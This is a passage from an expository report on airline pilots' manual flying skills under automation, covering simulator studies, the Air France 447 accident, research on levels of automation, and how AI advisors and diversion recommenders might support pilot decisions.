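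The scoring for manual flying was also coarse, so pilots could have become noticeably less precise without making an error that counted. Casner and colleagues counted speed errors only above 10 knots, altitude errors only above 300 feet, and departures from either radio beam only when the needle reached the end of its scale.

### Finer measures of hand-flying

Ebbatson used more sensitive measures in his main experiment, which he and his colleagues also published in a 2010 journal article. He tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline just after their annual licence check. In a simulator, they flew a raw-data approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down, then climbed away because they could not see the runway. An examiner rated 22% of them tolerable but weak, although none had failed the licence check.

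The pilots had flown an average of 25 flights in the previous month and had hand-flown the whole final approach on about three of them. Those with more hand-flown approaches held a steadier airspeed. After adjusting for total flying hours, the correlation between recent hand-flown approaches and variation in airspeed was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots. Total hours did not predict performance. Pilots who had spent more of their careers on older, less automated aircraft used gentler control movements, but they did not follow the flight path more accurately.

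Ebbatson appears to have compared recent practice with more than 70 measurements, of which 12 showed a significant relationship. Even if practice made no difference, three or four would probably appear significant by chance. The airspeed result was the strongest, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

Ebbatson expected larger effects in long-haul pilots, who may land only a few times a month. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, tested this with 27 long-haul captains on the Airbus A340 and 30 short-haul first officers on the smaller A320. A European airline picked almost all of them at random, which matters because confident pilots may be more likely to volunteer.

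The autopilot failed near the end of a simulated night flight, and the pilots had to land by hand on raw data. The captains' average deviation from each radio beam was more than twice that of the first officers, a difference that is almost certainly not due to chance. The effect sizes were 0.73 and 0.74, where 0.5 usually counts as large. Seven captains and two first officers went outside the licensing limits, though the difference in those counts could be due to chance.

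That comparison set older captains in a large aircraft against young first officers in a smaller one. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann reported results for 126 randomly selected pilots, probably including many of the same people. This time they had captains and first officers from both fleets. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give these averages for the four groups:

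| Group | Pilots | Age | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 24 | 3.5 |

Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul predicted accuracy better than anything else the researchers measured. Age is unlikely to explain this, because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers and had left flight school earlier.

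The 2018 paper also gives a sense of how large the loss might be. Pilots read their distance from the localiser, a radio beam, on a scale marked in dots, and one dot is the licensing limit. Between 1,000 feet and 270 feet, long-haul pilots were typically about a quarter of a dot off, compared with an eighth to a seventh of a dot for short-haul pilots. The average long-haul pilot was clearly less precise but still well within the limit. This fits what Casner and colleagues found, since their scoring would have missed a difference of this size.

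### What recent practice can explain

These studies show that pilots with more recent practice tend to fly more accurately. They don't show that any pilot's skill faded, because none of them tested the same pilots before and after a period with little practice.

In Ebbatson's study, skill could have led to more hand-flying rather than resulted from it. Pilots decide when to disconnect the autopilot, and those who are good at hand-flying may do it more often because they enjoy it. Haslbeck and colleagues largely avoided this problem, because a long-haul pilot cannot choose to make 16 landings a month. But their groups flew different aircraft, the A340 and the A320. The A340 is more than four times as heavy and approaches the runway faster. Airbus designs the two to handle alike, but the researchers acknowledged that pilots cannot fly them identically.

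The studies agree despite having different weaknesses, so recent practice probably explains at least part of the gap. Researchers could measure how much by giving extra practice to a randomly chosen half of a group of pilots and retesting everyone several months later.

There seems to have been little progress towards isolating the effect of a change in practice on pilots' later performance. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (September 2026), Gan and Gan took their aviation evidence from research published in 2010, 2014 and 2016, and concluded that none of it isolates this effect.

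### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain was resting, so two first officers were at the controls. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, although the ice affected the airspeed readings for only about a minute.

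Haslbeck and colleagues cite the accident as an example of inadequate manual skill. The pilot handled the aircraft badly, making large nose-up inputs at an altitude where small ones are enough, but the BEA's findings point to several other problems.

The BEA thought that being startled by the autopilot disconnecting helped to explain the pilot's excessive inputs. Even a pilot who flies skillfully under normal conditions can react this way.

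The crew also misread or missed the aircraft's warnings and displays. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The flight director disappeared and reappeared, at times showing a nose-up command. Later, the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

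Neither first officer had trained in hand-flying at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height, so they had never had these skills rather than losing them over time. Hand-flying more approaches into Paris would not have taught them. They could not easily have practised at high altitude in service either, because airliners there normally rely on the autopilot to keep a safe vertical distance from other traffic.

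The airspeed fault in Casner and colleagues' experiment is a rough comparison. Most of the pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but they knew they were in an experiment.

We can't tell from the accident how much skill airline pilots in general have lost. The investigators knew how one crew flew for a few minutes, but not how the same pilots would have flown five years earlier. Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, but those flights are much less famous. Estimating the loss across the profession requires testing many pilots, chosen without regard to whether they have had an accident.

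### What the rules require

In 2013, the FAA encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in both training and ordinary flights. According to Gan and Gan, it cited an increase in manual handling errors and said that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skill. Later that year, a joint working group of government and industry recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise hand-flying. In its 2022 guidance, *Flightpath Management*, the FAA likewise advises airlines to train pilots in manual flight and to have a policy on when to practise it. Airlines do not have to follow any of this advice.

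US airline pilots must make at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft every 90 days, either in flight or in a simulator. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to give pilots simulator training in flying slowly by hand, coping with unreliable airspeed and recovering from a full stall. That training is much closer to what the Air France crew needed than practising take-offs and landings.

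The 90-day rule sets a low standard. The long-haul first officers in the 126-pilot study averaged 2.4 landings a month, or about seven in 90 days, which is more than twice the US minimum. Yet they belonged to the less accurate fleet. The rule also counts landings but not minutes of hand-flying, so a pilot who disconnects the autopilot shortly before touchdown gets the same credit as one who hand-flies the whole approach.

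US rules require more of nuclear reactor operators. Gan and Gan explain that an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, or else complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take an operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year.

In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. The FAA also had little ability to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it had no good way to tell whether airlines were following its 2013 advice.

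According to the FAA's later figure, pilots hand-fly for a small part of flight time. This figure is an average, so it does not show which pilots hardly practise at all. Gan and Gan cite no newer count.

Pilots' own reports are a poor measure of how much they hand-fly. Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline, and 85% said they hand-flew as much as possible, allowing for weather and fatigue. That could mean two minutes or twenty, and it doesn't show whether they kept the flight director on. Aircraft already record when the autopilot is engaged, so measuring hand-flying directly should be technically possible.

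### Practising with passengers on board

Ebbatson describes an Airbus A321 crew who decided to hand-fly an approach to East Midlands Airport in good weather. They had not selected the right mode, so the flight director gave no command to descend, and the aircraft was left slightly too high. They turned the flight director off and continued on raw data, but the pilot could not stabilize the approach. The speed fell too low, and the tail struck the runway on landing, causing substantial damage.

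British investigators called the pilot's inadequate manual skill a significant factor. The case could support more practice, but it also shows the risk of practising on a passenger aircraft. The pilots Ebbatson interviewed called the problem a "catch 22" because they might stray from the flight path and increase their workload if they turned the automation off, but might lose their skills if they left it on.

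Hand-flying also makes more work for the pilot monitoring, who has to watch the flight path more closely while answering the radio. In busy airspace, other aircraft are closer and both pilots have less time to notice a mistake. Practising there is hard to justify when a simulator can provide the same approach without passengers and can add an engine failure.

The main difficulty with simulators is how little time pilots spend in them. The pilots in the 2014 study had four simulator sessions a year, and the long-haul captains still flew much less accurately than the short-haul first officers. But the captains' two most recent sessions had focused more on decision-making, while the first officers had reportedly practised manual flying. More sessions on hand-flying might have narrowed the gap.

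Hand-flying can reduce workload. Some pilots in Bhana's study said they disconnected the autopilot when they had too much programming to do, because steering the aircraft took less thought. That probably works only for pilots who have stayed in practice. Haslbeck and colleagues warn that crews at an airline with strict limits on hand-flying would increasingly depend on the automation never failing.

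The sensible compromise is to practise when the weather is good, traffic is light and both pilots are rested. For long-haul crews, who make few landings, Haslbeck and Hoermann also suggest flying both long-haul and short-haul aircraft, or switching between them more often.

What pilots practise also matters. Casner and colleagues thought steering by hand while following the flight director was probably not enough to keep a pilot's instrument scan sharp. It also gives pilots little practice at navigation or diagnosing faults.

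Pilots can practise some of these mental tasks with the autopilot on. For instance, they can work out where to begin the descent before looking at the computer's answer. Casner and colleagues recommended studying whether this kind of active monitoring preserves cognitive flying skills, but they were unsure that pilots could keep it up, because it is hard to concentrate on a system that seldom fails.

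## Ways to divide the work between pilot and machine

Designers can split most flight-deck jobs between pilot and computer in several ways, and each split leaves the pilot with a different amount to watch, decide and practise. For example, the computer could work out alone where to begin the descent, or the pilot could work it out before looking at the computer's answer.

### Four stages of help

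Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a way to describe the split. They argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Their model has four stages at which a machine can help:

1. Gathering information, such as reading the fuel gauges and drawing attention to an odd reading.
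2. Analysing it, such as working out that a tank is probably leaking and how long the fuel will last.
3. Choosing what to do, such as comparing the airports within reach and proposing one.
4. Acting, such as entering the new route and turning the aircraft.

A machine can do a little or a lot at each stage. At the third stage, it could list every airport within reach, recommend one, or pick one without the pilot's approval. Researchers say a system has a higher "degree of automation" if it does more within a stage or also takes on a later one. This ranking is only rough, because there is no agreed way to compare a system that does all the analysis but makes no recommendation with one that does little analysis but suggests an airport.

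Systems that work only at the first stage are still automation. The FAA's *Automation* (2003) defines the term to include any device that independently does something a person used to do.

### A fuel leak over the sea

A hypothetical emergency shows how the designs differ. A twin-engine airliner is two hours from its destination and one hour from an island airport. The left and right tanks should each hold 10 tonnes of fuel, but the right tank holds only 7 because fuel is leaking near the right engine at 6 tonnes an hour. The engines together burn another 5 tonnes an hour.

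The pilot notices that the tanks are uneven and considers opening the crossfeed valve, which lets the engines draw on either tank. This is a normal way to correct an imbalance, but here it would let fuel from the good tank leak out too. The aircraft would then lose 11 tonnes of fuel an hour and run out after about 93 minutes, almost half an hour short of its destination. The better plan is to leave the valve shut, deal with the leak and divert to the island.

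Something similar happened in 2001, when the crew of an Air Transat Airbus A330 opened the fuel crossfeed during a leak over the Atlantic. Both engines eventually stopped, but the crew glided to the Azores and everyone survived.

An AI system could help with the invented leak in at least five ways:

| Design | What the system does | Who starts the exchange | What the pilot must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
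| Points out facts | Reports that 3 tonnes are missing from the right tank | The system | Diagnose the leak, find the options, choose and act |
| Criticises the plan | Warns that opening the valve would feed the leak | The pilot, by stating or starting a plan | Notice the problem, make a plan, weigh the criticism and act |
| Recommends | Proposes keeping the valve shut and diverting to the island | The system, or the pilot by asking | Check the proposal, accept or reject it, and act |
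| Acts with consent | Prepares the diversion and flies it once the pilot agrees | The system | Check the plan, approve it and watch the result |
| Acts unless stopped | Announces the diversion and turns after a minute if nobody objects | The system | Notice the announcement and object in time if it is wrong |

The first three are AI advisors and the last two are AI co-pilots. The likely effects below are predicted from research on monitoring and practice, because leaks like this are too rare to provide data.

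Pointing out the missing fuel should greatly help the pilot notice the problem, because the gauge readings look harmless until someone compares them with the fuel the engines have used. It helps less with deciding what to do, because a tired pilot might still conclude that the gauge is faulty, or understand the leak and choose a poor airport. The pilot still practices diagnosing and planning, but may get less practice at spotting discrepancies if the system always reports them first.

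The design that criticises plans does not help a pilot who hasn't noticed the leak, but it could prevent the worst mistake in the example once the pilot reaches for the crossfeed valve. It should also preserve more of the pilot's practice at planning than a recommendation would, since the pilot has to come up with a plan first. However, a pilot who has already settled on a plan may resist criticism of it, and the system can only comment on plans it knows about.

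If a recommendation is right, it could produce the best decision in the shortest time. But it also directs the pilot's attention to one airport. If the system has no record that the island's runway is closed, the pilot may not think to ask. Pilots get some practice from judging a finished proposal, but less than from finding and comparing the options themselves.

A machine that acts with consent saves the pilot from having to program the new route during an emergency. But agreeing takes one button press, while refusing means doing the whole job by hand, so a busy pilot has a reason to agree regardless of the plan's quality.

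A system that acts unless stopped treats silence as agreement, even when the pilot is silent because a controller is talking. This design makes sense when both pilots are incapacitated, or when waiting a few seconds would be fatal. A crew with an hour of fuel left has time to decide, so the design would make them less attentive and give them less practice, for little benefit.

How much practice pilots lose to an AI advisor depends mostly on what it does on ordinary flights. A pilot may never face a fuel leak, but will check fuel and consider alternative airports on hundreds of flights. A system that makes recommendations only in emergencies would take away much less practice than one that also does this everyday work.

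### Taking over when the automation fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested several similar arrangements in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants solved car-navigation problems with an expert system, a program that recommends answers from stored rules. Depending on their group, they decided unaided, chose with a recommendation, approved the system's choice, could veto it, or left everything to the system. The system then failed, and they had to decide alone.

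People who had left everything to the system took longer to decide after the failure than those who had worked unaided. They could still report basic facts about the situation but had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant. The intermediate arrangements did less harm. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the harm was a shift from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one.

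Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined this experiment with 17 others in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked the designs in each experiment by degree of automation, then checked whether the results followed the same order. A correlation of +1 means an outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
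|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally helped people until it failed, and then they did worse than with less automation. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations measure how consistent this pattern was, but not how many seconds people lost or how many mistakes they made. The result for situation awareness was also borderline. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments and rose in two, with no effect in the other four.

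The researchers found a much stronger pattern in six experiments that compared help with understanding a situation to help with choosing what to do. In these experiments, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. The researchers suggested that people who choose their own actions stay aware enough to take over. If so, the most important boundary in the fuel example is between pointing out facts and recommending a diversion. Where criticism belongs is less clear, because the system has to evaluate possible actions but the pilot still has to think of one.

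The figure of −0.90 deserves caution because, going by the results for the individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. The direction is plausible, but two experiments are too few to establish how sharp the boundary is.

Leaving the final action to the human may also help. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) used a combat task in which a computer found and identified the target. Participants who kept control over releasing the weapon responded faster on a separate monitoring task than those whose automation did everything. This favours automation that acts with human consent over automation that acts alone, though it does not show that giving consent is as good as working out the plan oneself.

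Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people doing a control task recovered worse from failures if the computer had been carrying out the actions. But they had better situation awareness when the computer chose among the options, perhaps because this left them more time to look around. One experiment of this kind is not enough to dismiss the boundary, but it is a reason to doubt that taking a choice away from people always harms their awareness.

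### Evidence from working crews

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used participants other than students. One of the four used airline pilots, but it contributed no result for performance after the automation had failed, so the meta-analysis gives no direct evidence of how airline pilots take over.

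They also questioned whether real equipment fits into neat levels. According to a report for the FAA, several airlines' policies at first ranked their automation from low to high, but the airlines later abandoned the ranking. Pilots can combine the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle in different ways, and those combinations do not fall into a single order from low to high.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full simulator as they followed procedures with different amounts of computer help. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers did not find the expected loss of performance during failures.

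Wickens and Onnasch, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, replied with colleagues in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection was that the automation itself had not failed. A valve in the plant stuck open, but the software that helped the crew with its procedures kept working. They also noted that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. Each condition had only eight crews, so a real effect could have gone undetected. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

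The objection is sound, but it also shows why the nuclear result matters for pilots. A fuel leak is a failure of the aircraft. An advisor that keeps working may well help the crew deal with it, and more help could be better. The lumberjack effect applies when the advisor itself is wrong or unavailable. Designers have to consider both situations, and the weight each deserves depends on how often the advisor fails compared with how often it rescues a crew from another problem. Wickens and colleagues themselves regard the size of the effect in real workplaces as an open question.

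Limited automation can also fail badly. In a simulated air traffic control experiment published in 2025, 192 people watched for aircraft that were about to come too close to each other. Some had software that highlighted these conflicts, some had software that resolved them, and some had both. When only the resolving software failed, people who still had highlighting noticed about 24 seconds sooner than those without it. But the miss rate was 42 percentage points higher among people who had only highlighting and lost it than among people whose resolving software failed.

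They had apparently relied on the highlights to know where to look. A pilot whose advisor always points out missing fuel could come to rely on it in the same way, and would then be poorly prepared to notice the problem if the advisor failed to flag it. A system that gives people information without recommendations may protect their judgement but make them search for information less thoroughly.

### Letting the computer watch the pilot

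All of these arrangements leave the pilot checking the machine to some extent. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry suggested an alternative in *Flight-Deck Automation: Promises and Problems* (1980). They treated control and monitoring as separate jobs, either of which could be automated without the other, so a pilot could fly while a computer checked for mistakes.

The usual roles can be reversed, so that the pilot flies and the computer monitors. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, Sellen and Horvitz (2023) compare this to a spell-checker, which leaves the writing to a person and marks possible errors. Terrain warnings already work in a similar way. The arrangement is attractive because computers do not get bored and the pilot keeps flying.

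The weakness is false alarms. Suppose a pilot makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 actions, and a computer flags 95% of the mistakes but also 1% of the correct actions. Over 100,000 actions, it would catch 95 of the 100 mistakes and raise 999 false alarms. About 91% of its alarms would be false, so pilots would soon have good reason to ignore them.

Better sensors would not remove all of these false alarms, because the same action can be right or wrong depending on what the pilot intends. A descent below the planned altitude could be a mistake, or the pilot could be following a new instruction from a controller. A computer that monitors pilots therefore needs information about what they intend.

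Two early projects worked on this problem. The Pilot's Associate, which the US military began funding in the 1980s, was meant for fighter pilots flying alone. Separate programs assessed the situation, checked the aircraft's systems and planned the mission and tactics. Another inferred what the pilot was trying to do so the system could offer the right information at the right time. The pilot could also authorise the system to carry out some tasks, so it was partly an AI co-pilot.

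The German Cockpit Assistant System, or CASSY, was closer to an advisor. Reiner Onken's group at the armed forces university in Munich developed it for ordinary instrument flights. CASSY compared the crew's actions with a stored model of what pilots should do at that point in the flight. When the two differed, it tried to determine whether the crew had made a mistake or changed their plan. It responded to a mistake with a spoken hint and to a change of plan by revising its own.

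Researchers flew CASSY on a test aircraft in 1994. A short series of test flights could show that the approach was workable, but not whether pilots would still listen to its hints after years of use, or whether they would start to rely on it to catch their errors. Having the pilot fly while the machine monitors reduces complacency but also shifts it. Pilots may check the flight path more carefully when they are flying it, yet check their own work less because the machine is checking it too.

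### What "peer" could mean

People use "co-pilot", "advisor" and "peer" loosely for systems like these. Sellen and Horvitz describe an AI co-pilot as a partner that helps monitor the situation and takes over tasks as needed, but they stress that it is subordinate to the pilot.

An AI advisor is only partly comparable to a human first officer, who is subordinate to the captain but often flies the aircraft. People who call the advisor a "peer" are presumably thinking of how two pilots check each other's thinking.

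In cross-checking, the most familiar example, one pilot calculates how much fuel will remain on arrival and the other does so separately. As with the false fire warning, a second check adds little if it relies on the same source, so a useful AI peer would need a source besides the gauge the pilot is reading.

Crews also depend on junior pilots speaking up. Investigators of the 1977 Tenerife disaster cited the junior crew's reluctance to challenge their captain as a contributing factor. An AI advisor has no career to protect, so it lacks that reason to stay silent, but it may still be easy to dismiss. If the captain ignores a warning, the advisor can only repeat it or make it louder, whereas a first officer can take the controls.

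A third habit is to ask for the other person's opinion before giving one's own. Some captains do this with the first officer, because a junior pilot who has heard the captain's answer may simply agree with it. An advisor could do the same during the fuel leak by asking the pilot which airport looks best before recommending the island. The pilot would then have to think through the problem, and any disagreement would reveal something worth discussing.

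Withholding advice takes time and may irritate the pilot. If the pilot is mistakenly opening the crossfeed valve, the advisor should say "stop", as a good first officer would, instead of asking an open question.

The main objection to calling any machine a peer is that it bears no responsibility. The captain answers for the flight and both pilots share the danger of a bad decision, while a machine has no licence or life to lose. It also shares much less of the situation. In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, the AI ethicist Sami Makaleinen notes that pilots constantly compare what they perceive, such as by asking whether the other heard a strange sound. They also keep each other alert and calm. An advisor connected to the fuel system might have no data on the sound or on how frightened the pilot is.

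Defenders of the word can reply that it describes a way of working, not a status. Two people can usefully check each other's calculations even if only one will be blamed for a mistake. By the same reasoning, an advisor can give a second answer, challenge a plan or wait for the pilot's view without being responsible for the flight.

This answers the point about responsibility well, but it doesn't deal with the lack of context. A second opinion is valuable only if whoever gives it knows enough about the problem, and a machine may lack information that both pilots take for granted. The pilot therefore needs to know what the advisor has and hasn't considered. If the advisor recommends the island without having checked whether the runway is open, it should say so, because a pilot who thinks of it as a peer may assume it has checked.

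## Advisors that recommend a decision

Airlines train pilots to follow a routine for decisions such as where to divert. In one common version, FORDEC, they gather the facts, list the options, weigh the risks and benefits, decide, execute the decision and later check that it still makes sense. In recommendation-centric support, the computer does much of the work in the first three steps, and its main output is a proposed decision, usually an airport and a runway.

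Pilots sometimes need help deciding where to land in an emergency. NASA developed the Emergency Landing Planner for situations such as aircraft damage or severe weather, and Meuleau and colleagues compared it with other aids in a simulator in 2013. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) reports that many of the pilots in that test preferred a long runway to a shorter one with better weather and wind. Those who made a poor choice to get a longer runway tended to crash. In very poor weather, pilots generally made quicker and better decisions with the planner.

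### How a diversion recommender works

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, describe a later NASA program, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, that uses the same method. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed a simpler airport-ranking application in a project called NICo, with single-pilot flight in mind. González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues, in *DLR Project NICo*, describe the version for pilots' tablets, and Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, in *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, describe a desktop prototype. These programs work in roughly the same way:

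1. They collect data. NASA's later planner uses the aircraft's position and equipment status, the terrain, weather reports and forecasts, and the condition of each runway within 200 nautical miles.
2. They work out what the aircraft can still do. Flaps that jam partly extended increase both fuel consumption and landing distance. A jammed rudder on an Airbus A320 lowers the crosswind limit for landing to 15 knots.
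3. They rule out unusable runways, such as those that are too short or have too much crosswind. The NICo prototype colours these red and gives the reason when the user points at one, so a pilot can see what it has rejected.
4. They score what is left. NASA's planner estimates the risks of the flight to the airport, the approach and the landing, and combines them into a probability of landing at the first attempt. The NICo tablet application uses distance, fuel on arrival, spare runway after stopping and crosswind. It weights all four equally unless the pilot changes the weights.
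5. They rank the options. NICo uses a method called TOPSIS, which imagines an ideal airport with the best value found on every factor and a worst airport with the worst value on every factor. An option's score is its distance from the worst, divided by the sum of its distances from the worst and the ideal. A score of 1 means it matches the ideal.
6. They explain the result, with anything from a single number to a sentence about each phase of the flight.

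None of this requires machine learning. It does require someone to decide in advance which factors count.

### How one missing factor changes the answer

Suppose a passenger appears to be having a heart attack, and the planned destination is 90 minutes away. An invented recommender finds four airports within reach and drops one because of fog. It scores the other three from 0 to 10 on three factors:

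| Airport | Flying time (40%) | Spare runway (30%) | Weather (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7.8 |
| Birch | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Cedar | 4 | 8 | 9 | 6.7 |

Alder's total is 0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.8, so the recommender proposes Alder. But it has no data on hospitals, and the nearest one to Alder that can treat a heart attack is more than an hour away by road. Suppose medical care deserves 30% of the weight, and the other three factors share the remaining 70% in the same proportions as before:

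| Airport | Old total × 0.7 | Medical care (30%) | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 5.5 | 2 | 6.1 |
| Birch | 5.0 | 9 | 7.7 |
| Cedar | 4.7 | 7 | 6.8 |

Alder falls from first to last. The result doesn't depend much on the 30%, because Birch overtakes Alder once medical care gets more than about 8% of the weight.

The original recommendation gives the pilot no hint of the problem. An explanation that Alder is the closest airport and has good weather would be true but would not reveal the problem. Letting the pilot adjust the weights would not help either, because medical care has no weight to adjust.

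Existing recommenders leave out some factors that matter when choosing an airport. NASA's Emergency Landing Planner does not account for an airport's medical and maintenance facilities. Paul and colleagues showed the NICo prototype to 14 pilots, and 13 said its filter for airports that suit their airline did not cover what an airline needs. Pilots asked for information on maintenance, medical care and ground handling, and on whether the airport had another runway in case one closed. Designers can add these factors, but they can't list everything that might matter on a particular day.

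### Thirty pilots and a poor route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what pilots do with a recommendation that overlooks something. They asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights around storms and randomly assigned ten to each of three designs:

- In the sketching design, pilots drew their own routes and the computer calculated fuel, arrival time and altitudes.
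- In the on-request design, pilots could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain.
- In the automatic design, pilots had both of those tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as the case began.

All the pilots worked through the same four cases. In the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that might have merged, although a route to the west was better. The computer had treated the forecast as certain, so it counted the gap between the storms as clear.

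One of the ten sketching pilots chose the poor eastern route, compared with three in the on-request group and four in the automatic group. The researchers had predicted that some pilots would accept the computer's proposal, but these numbers are small, and a gap as large as one against four would occur about 30% of the time even if the design made no difference.

Before choosing, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several then rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence late in the flight and went back to the computer's proposal. They didn't seem to consider that the storms beside the eastern route might not follow the forecast. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

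These pilots had checked the recommendation by comparing it with an alternative, but they rejected the alternative for a single fault while the recommendation remained the default. Telling them to look at other options would probably not have helped, because they already had.

In the first case, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer accepted one that turned close to a storm. Two of the ten sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed farther away. The difference was statistically significant. Layton and colleagues thought that drawing the route leg by leg made the sketching pilots zoom in on the point where it passed the storm, and so consider what would happen if the storm moved. Both routes were reasonable on the day.

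The computer's help was useful in the second case. Four sketching pilots flew south into a headwind, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel, while 19 of the other 20 pilots went north. Three of the sketching pilots had never looked at the wind map. In the third case, another sketching pilot went all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route.

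The recommendations therefore helped pilots find efficient routes among many possibilities but did little to prompt them to think about uncertainty. A designer who judged the system only on fuel use would have missed this weakness.

### Describing the problem or prescribing the response

Pilots have several minutes to think when replanning a route, but icing during an approach is more urgent. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied how pilots handle it in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond.

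Both displays helped pilots when they were accurate. When the displays were inaccurate, pilots performed worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

This is probably because a description is easier to check than an instruction. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both cause a stall, but the pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a wing stall and raise it to recover from a tail stall. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail can compare this with how the aircraft feels, whereas an instruction to raise the nose requires the pilot to first work out, in very little time, what diagnosis it assumes.

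Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice unless designers can count on perfect reliability. That standard may be too strict, because a command display that was wrong once in a million uses and saved two seconds whenever it was right could still prevent more accidents than it caused. But aids that interpret uncertain data, such as icing and diversion systems, are unlikely to be nearly that reliable.

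### What explanations did to trust

The NASA studies tested whether explanations increase trust, meaning that pilots rely on the system more. Designers often hope for a slightly different effect, that explanations will help pilots recognise bad advice. Pilots' trust would then be better placed, because they would rely on the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Researchers can only detect this improvement if some of the advice is wrong or incomplete.

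Ho and colleagues had 12 commercial pilots work through six diversions on presentation slides, which listed the possible airports in random order. Some slides gave only basic information about each airport. Others added the planner's estimate of the chance of landing at the first attempt, and the fullest version also gave reasons, such as a crosswind that was too strong. Average trust was higher with each addition, but only the difference between the versions with the least and most information was statistically significant. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons.

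In half of the diversions, the pilots had a relevant fact that the planner lacked, such as a passenger's medical emergency. The researchers compared the pilots' ranking of the airports with the planner's, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

| | Basic information | With the chance of landing | With the chance and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had the same facts as the pilots | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
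| Planner lacked a relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Agreement rose with explanations in the first row, as it should if explanations led to better-placed trust. But in the second row, where agreement should then have stayed low, it was also highest when pilots could read the planner's reasons. We would expect this if good reasons made pilots forget what the planner had left out.

Neither change was statistically significant, and each figure comes from only about a dozen rankings. Ho and colleagues suggested that over-trust or differences between the scenarios might account for the changes. The study therefore raises concern about explanations but does not show that they do harm.

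Sadler and colleagues used a more realistic simulation with similar levels of explanation. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground staff and chose diversions for six aircraft at a time. The computer recorded whether the pilots looked at the airport weather or approach charts on which a recommendation depended. They did so for 62% to 65% of recommendations without an explanation, but only 28% to 44% when they saw the chance of landing, with or without reasons, and their trust again rose.

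Some of this reduction in checking was selective. When the planner showed a good chance of landing, pilots looked into other airports about 38% of the time, compared with 74% when it gave no figure. When the chance was between 40% and 65%, they looked into other airports about three-quarters of the time at every level of explanation. With six aircraft to divert and little time, it makes sense to concentrate on the ones in most danger.

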